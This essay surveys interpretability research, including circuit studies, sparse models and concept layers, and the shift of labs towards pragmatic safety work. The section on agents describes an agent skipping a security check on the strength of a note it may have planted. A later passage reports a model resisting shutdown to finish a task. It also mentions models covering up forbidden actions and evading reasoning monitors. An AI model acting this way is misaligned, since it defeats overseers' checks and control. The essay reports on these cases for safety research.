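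As Greenblatt argued, a safety researcher would rarely need all of them. In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as ready-made detectors of harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. These results about usefulness would hold even if nobody could ever understand a whole model.

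### Agents that keep notes and use tools

Krueger's "bonus reason" holds that deployed systems draw on outside resources. If so, researchers will have to understand more than the model. AI agents now use such resources routinely. For example, an agent that spends several hours writing software might search the web, run tests and save notes to a file. It might later reread a note that a security check is unnecessary, and skip the check.

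A researcher who examined the model's activations at that step might establish that the note caused the decision, but not where the note came from. The model might have written it earlier to get around the check, copied it from a web page, or found it in a file that a user supplied. To find out, the researcher would need the file's history and a record of the earlier steps. Potts's description of networks as closed systems does not cover this case, and Google DeepMind's researchers list tool calls and long interactions among the reasons that near-complete reverse engineering still feels far out of reach. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post, goes further and presents the combination of agent and environment as plausibly irreducible, in which case running it would be the most efficient way to predict its behaviour.

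But some outside resources are easier to read than the model. The agent's notes and much of its reasoning are in English. Nanda told Wiblin about a model that resisted being shut down while it was working on ten maths problems. His team read its written reasoning and found, without needing to examine its activations, that it was trying to finish the task. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance fell to zero.

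This advantage may not last. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Krueger's point therefore implies that full understanding is harder to reach, but there is still plenty of useful work for interpretability. Arthur Conmy, then at Redwood, said in the thread that the research might still work in such settings. Krueger replied that it could if people used it to stop a system from recruiting outside resources before it was too late.

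### Why two laboratories changed direction

Nanda and Conmy helped write Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement that its team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a task on which it can measure progress, and tries the simplest methods first. The authors were disappointed by their own and others' progress on ambitious reverse engineering. They also wanted results within about ten years, and gave particular weight to the possibility that AGI would arrive in two to five years.

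The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The researchers had expected a classifier built on the autoencoders' readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. The features also worked poorly for making models forget dangerous knowledge. They were more useful for exploration, and helped reveal a hidden goal in one model and signs of planning in others. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders because the benefits did not justify the field's investment.

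Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It needs to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and to catch misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text looks tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

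Most of these reasons concern usefulness and time. A laboratory that expects AGI within a few years could sensibly drop a twenty-year project even if it thought the project would succeed. The persistent errors of sparse autoencoders and the difficulty of giving a complete account are some evidence against weak tractability, but the DeepMind researchers say they cannot rule out that more ambitious goals would work with time and investment. Both laboratories have moved towards the "danger detector" that Krueger was willing to accept in 2022. However, they have found other ways to study trained networks rather than following his suggestion to design understandable ones.

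## Whether extracting a mechanism is easier than building it in

Krueger's case for engineering depends on whether finding the principles of intelligence inside a trained network is easier than building them into a system. He saw no reason to expect that it would be, but Neel Nanda gave him one in the thread.

### Pieces that people can understand but not assemble

In Nanda's version of strong tractability, AGI-level systems consist of interpretable pieces that people might still be unable to assemble. He thought this was probably not true, but that it would be "a massive win for alignment" if it were. He doubted that people could assemble the pieces because which pieces form, why they form and how they connect are likely to be very subtle, and training with a lot of computing power would find all this more easily than human engineers. Similarly, students can follow many mathematical proofs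 line by line that they would never have found.

Krueger held that one can approach any degree of interpretability either by extracting a mechanism from a trained network or by building it in. He thought it was "not at all clear" that starting from a trained network was easier, and that it was probably best to do some of both.

The P-versus-NP-style argument that Krueger mentions counts against his own position. It takes some work to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but it is quick to check that 89 and 97 do. If mechanisms of intelligence are like this, training could do the hard work of finding them, and people would only have to recognise them.

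Krueger saw two weaknesses in this argument. First, a trained network is a mass of parameters, and researchers still have to find the circuit in it. Second, as he wrote in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, the argument assumes that people will reliably recognise a good interpretation when they have one. There is no test for an explanation of a network as simple as multiplying 89 and 97 to check that they are the right factors.

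Despite the first weakness, a researcher with a trained network has two advantages over an engineer who starts from scratch. The researcher knows that the network contains a working mechanism, and can test guesses about it by changing parts of the network and observing the effects.

### How a small network adds

Lawrence Chan cited two successes of this kind of research in the thread, one of which was Nanda's work on modular addition. Nanda and his colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. There are only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so the researchers could test the network on all of them.

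The network does the task in three steps:

1. It converts each number to a position on a circle, which it stores as a sine and a cosine.
2. It combines the two positions using the school formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching formula for sines. This gives the position of the sum.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The cosine is largest when the angle is zero, so the right answer gets the highest score.

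On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 therefore scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.87, only slightly less, and with 113 numbers on the circle the gap would be far smaller. The network avoids this problem by using several circles, each with a different spacing between consecutive numbers. If a second clock moves 150° for each hour, the neighbours score −0.87 on it. Adding the scores from both clocks gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and 1 for the best wrong answers.

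The network that Nanda's team studied used five circles. A formula of five cosines accounted for about 95% of the variation in its output scores. The network also performed better when the researchers removed the components outside those circles. This is close to a complete explanation of the algorithm, although the network's neurons only approximate the multiplication in step 2.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

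Chan's other example came from GPT-2 small, a language model with about 125 million parameters. Kevin Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research studied how the model continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object.

The model has 144 attention heads, components that move information from earlier words to later ones. Wang's team found 26 that matter for this task. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers a third group away from "John". That group attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and copies it to the output. The circuit also contains heads that work against the right answer, and backup heads that take over when researchers disable the main ones.

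On its own, the circuit reproduced 87% of the full model's preference for "Mary" over "John". The team's stricter tests found gaps, and the explanation covered the attention heads in much more detail than the layers of neurons between them. It is a good partial account of one narrow behaviour among the model's many thousands.

Krueger said he was "very unconvinced" by these results. Scott Emmons asked him why, but he did not answer in the thread. Chan thought many people three years earlier would have said that nobody would ever find a non-trivial circuit in a model of this size. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had not seen many people surprised. He had hoped for much more when he first saw Chris Olah's work six years earlier, and thought understanding had barely kept up with changes in how people build networks.

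Habryka's disappointment still has some basis. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters trained on algorithmic tasks. ARC offers them as test cases because the field is not close to fully understanding them, at least by ARC's demanding standard.

Chan also conceded to Krueger that nobody had taken a large network and fully reverse-engineered an algorithm that people could not have written more easily themselves. A programmer can write modular addition in one line and find the name that occurs once with a short script. The clearest circuits researchers have extracted since then are not counterexamples, because they perform tasks such as closing quotation marks, which are just as easy to program.

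Krueger's premise has held up well for single mechanisms, but Nanda's objection was mostly about combining many of them. Writing a rule for Mary and John is easy once somebody has thought of the case. A language model, however, handles a vast number of such cases together, and neither engineers nor interpretability researchers have a list of them.

### Training a network to be readable

Krueger compared repairing a design that people understand with studying a network after training. Engineers can also train a network under constraints that make it easier to understand. Training still finds the mechanism, as Nanda wanted, but they limit the form it can take.

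Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights, the parameters that connect one part of a network to another, to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

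The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. To find the smallest circuit that could do each task well, they froze as many parts of the model as possible at their average values and kept the rest. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the model reaches the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

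Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages the open brackets over all the preceding text instead of counting them. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but if the list runs on to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability.

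The explanation predicted a failure that nobody had built into the test, which is good evidence that it is right. The failure also illustrates a drawback of getting mechanisms from training, because a programmer would have written a counter, which works for lists of any length.

The team explained three circuits by hand, which they had chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. The results show that a constraint can make parts of a language model readable in considerable detail, but not yet that this is possible for a model people would want to use. Larger sparse models can be both more capable and more readable, but the team found it hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

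### Recognising the right circuit

A small, sensible-looking circuit can still be wrong. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on children's stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. He then applied the circuit search to a nonsense task, in which the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, even though there was no reason for the original model to contain a mechanism for this task.

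Drori also used a simplified version of the Mary and John task, with prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A circuit can choose the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Both rules work when the names differ in gender, as they always did in the examples used for the search. The original model was still right 81% of the time when the names had the same gender, so it must have been using the first rule. But the search often returned a circuit that used the second.

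This bears on Krueger's doubt about the P versus NP argument, because someone who saw only the circuit and its score would have accepted the wrong explanation. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. He set unused parts to zero, and he thinks that freezing them at their average, as OpenAI did, might have given more faithful circuits. Gao's team had already acknowledged that its circuits fell short of the strictest standard of faithfulness. Researchers have similar trouble with ordinary models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which one popular method found markedly different circuits for the same behaviour when researchers paraphrased the prompts.

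In a July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined one weight at a time instead of choosing a task in advance. They set the weight to zero, recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. For example, one weight mattered at the Python words "import" and "from". They then checked each rule on text not used to write it.

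| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The method may have missed some interpretable weights because its rules covered nearby words and symbols and could not express broader ideas, such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

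Dense models may still be readable at some levels, despite their low figures. Cammarata's audits suggested that most neurons in one dense model have a single main function. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the computation in ordinary models can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. If the neurons are already usable, there is less reason to use a specially trained model.

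### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, and write that sparse models like these are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

Part of the problem is hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply large blocks of numbers. When the nonzero weights are scattered among thousands of zeros, a chip must either multiply the zeros too or use slower circuits. On Nvidia's H100, the fast circuits can do about 989 trillion operations a second and the slower ones about 60 trillion. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for the wiring that takes each weight to the right place, so the researchers think sparse models cannot be as efficient as dense ones.

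Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about whether the penalty has to be so large. One argued that deep learning works because it can organise its knowledge in whatever way suits the data, so a weak constraint would leave the network almost as messy as before and a strong one would badly impair it. Discovering how the knowledge is really organised and building that in would avoid this problem, and could make a system more readable and more capable.

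A member of the OpenAI team replied that 100 to 1,000 was quite pessimistic, because the team had focused on getting the method to work and had not tried very hard to make it efficient. He did not expect to match the best training methods, but thought the gap could shrink a lot. He said a readable model 100 times behind the frontier, or about one GPT generation, would still be very valuable for developing a theory of intelligence.

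The other commenter hoped that such a model would show engineers how to build better ones, perhaps with separate parts for knowledge, planning and goals. This would be the best outcome for John Wentworth's idea of studying the elephant to learn how to make an engine. The OpenAI researcher doubted it and expected ordinary research to improve efficiency far more for the same effort, because the understanding needed for efficiency is at a different level from that needed to predict how a model will behave in new situations.

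Even a much smaller penalty would be a serious problem for strong tractability, because a developer whose model costs ten times as much to train and run as a rival's is much less competitive.

OpenAI's team also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at each step. In the sparse model, they found the value that records the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a dense model with only four layers. If bridges worked on large models, developers could keep their efficient systems and use a sparse model to interpret them, perhaps for one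 important behaviour such as deception. That would be a success for interpretability, although engineering the sparse model would support it.

A member of the team seems to agree. Their forum note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to train new models as a downside that they "put up with" because it makes the circuits so clean.

### A readable layer on an ordinary model

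In August 2026, the company Guide Labs reported a much less demanding kind of constraint. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Most of it is a transformer that fills in missing words, several at a time. The unusual part is a concept module between the transformer and the final step, which scores each possible word.

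To train the module, the company first made a list of more than 33,000 concepts, from broad topics to tones such as sarcasm, and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. The module takes the list of numbers that the transformer produces for each position and splits it into three parts, so that

word score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder.

The known concepts are those on the company's list. The unknown concepts are a much larger set that the model learns without labels, to capture what the list leaves out. Each concept adds a definite amount to the score of each word, so a user can see which known concepts raised a word's score. The user can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

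Building in the module appears to reduce performance only slightly. The researchers trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computation, and report that the reduction is small and stays the same as models get larger. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times more computation.

The evidence on scaling is mixed. The list of concepts stays the same size as the models grow, so the module makes up about 89% of the smallest models and only 4% of Steerling-8B. The researchers acknowledge that this handicaps the small models and makes improvement with size look steeper than it is. Steerling-8B also did slightly worse at predicting text than the trend from the smaller models suggested. Still, it comes close to its peers with less computation, which makes it far more competitive than a model that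 needs 100 times more.

It is also much less thoroughly understood. The three parts of a word's score always add up exactly because the remainder is whatever the concepts miss, so the exact sum doesn't show how large each part is. The researchers' main measure also counts known and unknown concepts together. If known concepts contributed 3 to a score of 10, unknown ones 6 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 90%, although only 30% of the score would come from concepts with a human label. The labels can also be incomplete. Madsen's team gives the example of a "sports" concept that carries hidden information about gender.

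The module also does not explain the computation in the transformer, which runs first. Suppose the model advises against taking a drug during pregnancy. The module might show that concepts for pregnancy and drug safety raised the score of the word "avoid", but not how the transformer identified this drug as dangerous or whether it had confused the drug with another one. The researchers acknowledge this limit, writing that "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of such designs, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) say that concept models with an extra unlabelled channel gain ability, but their explanations match their computation less closely.

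Krueger counts a system as interpretable only if people can fully understand its workings, so Steerling-8B does not qualify. The model does support a weaker version of strong tractability, in which developers can make some useful part of a model readable without giving up much. Somebody would still have to reverse-engineer the transformer to learn why it activated a concept.
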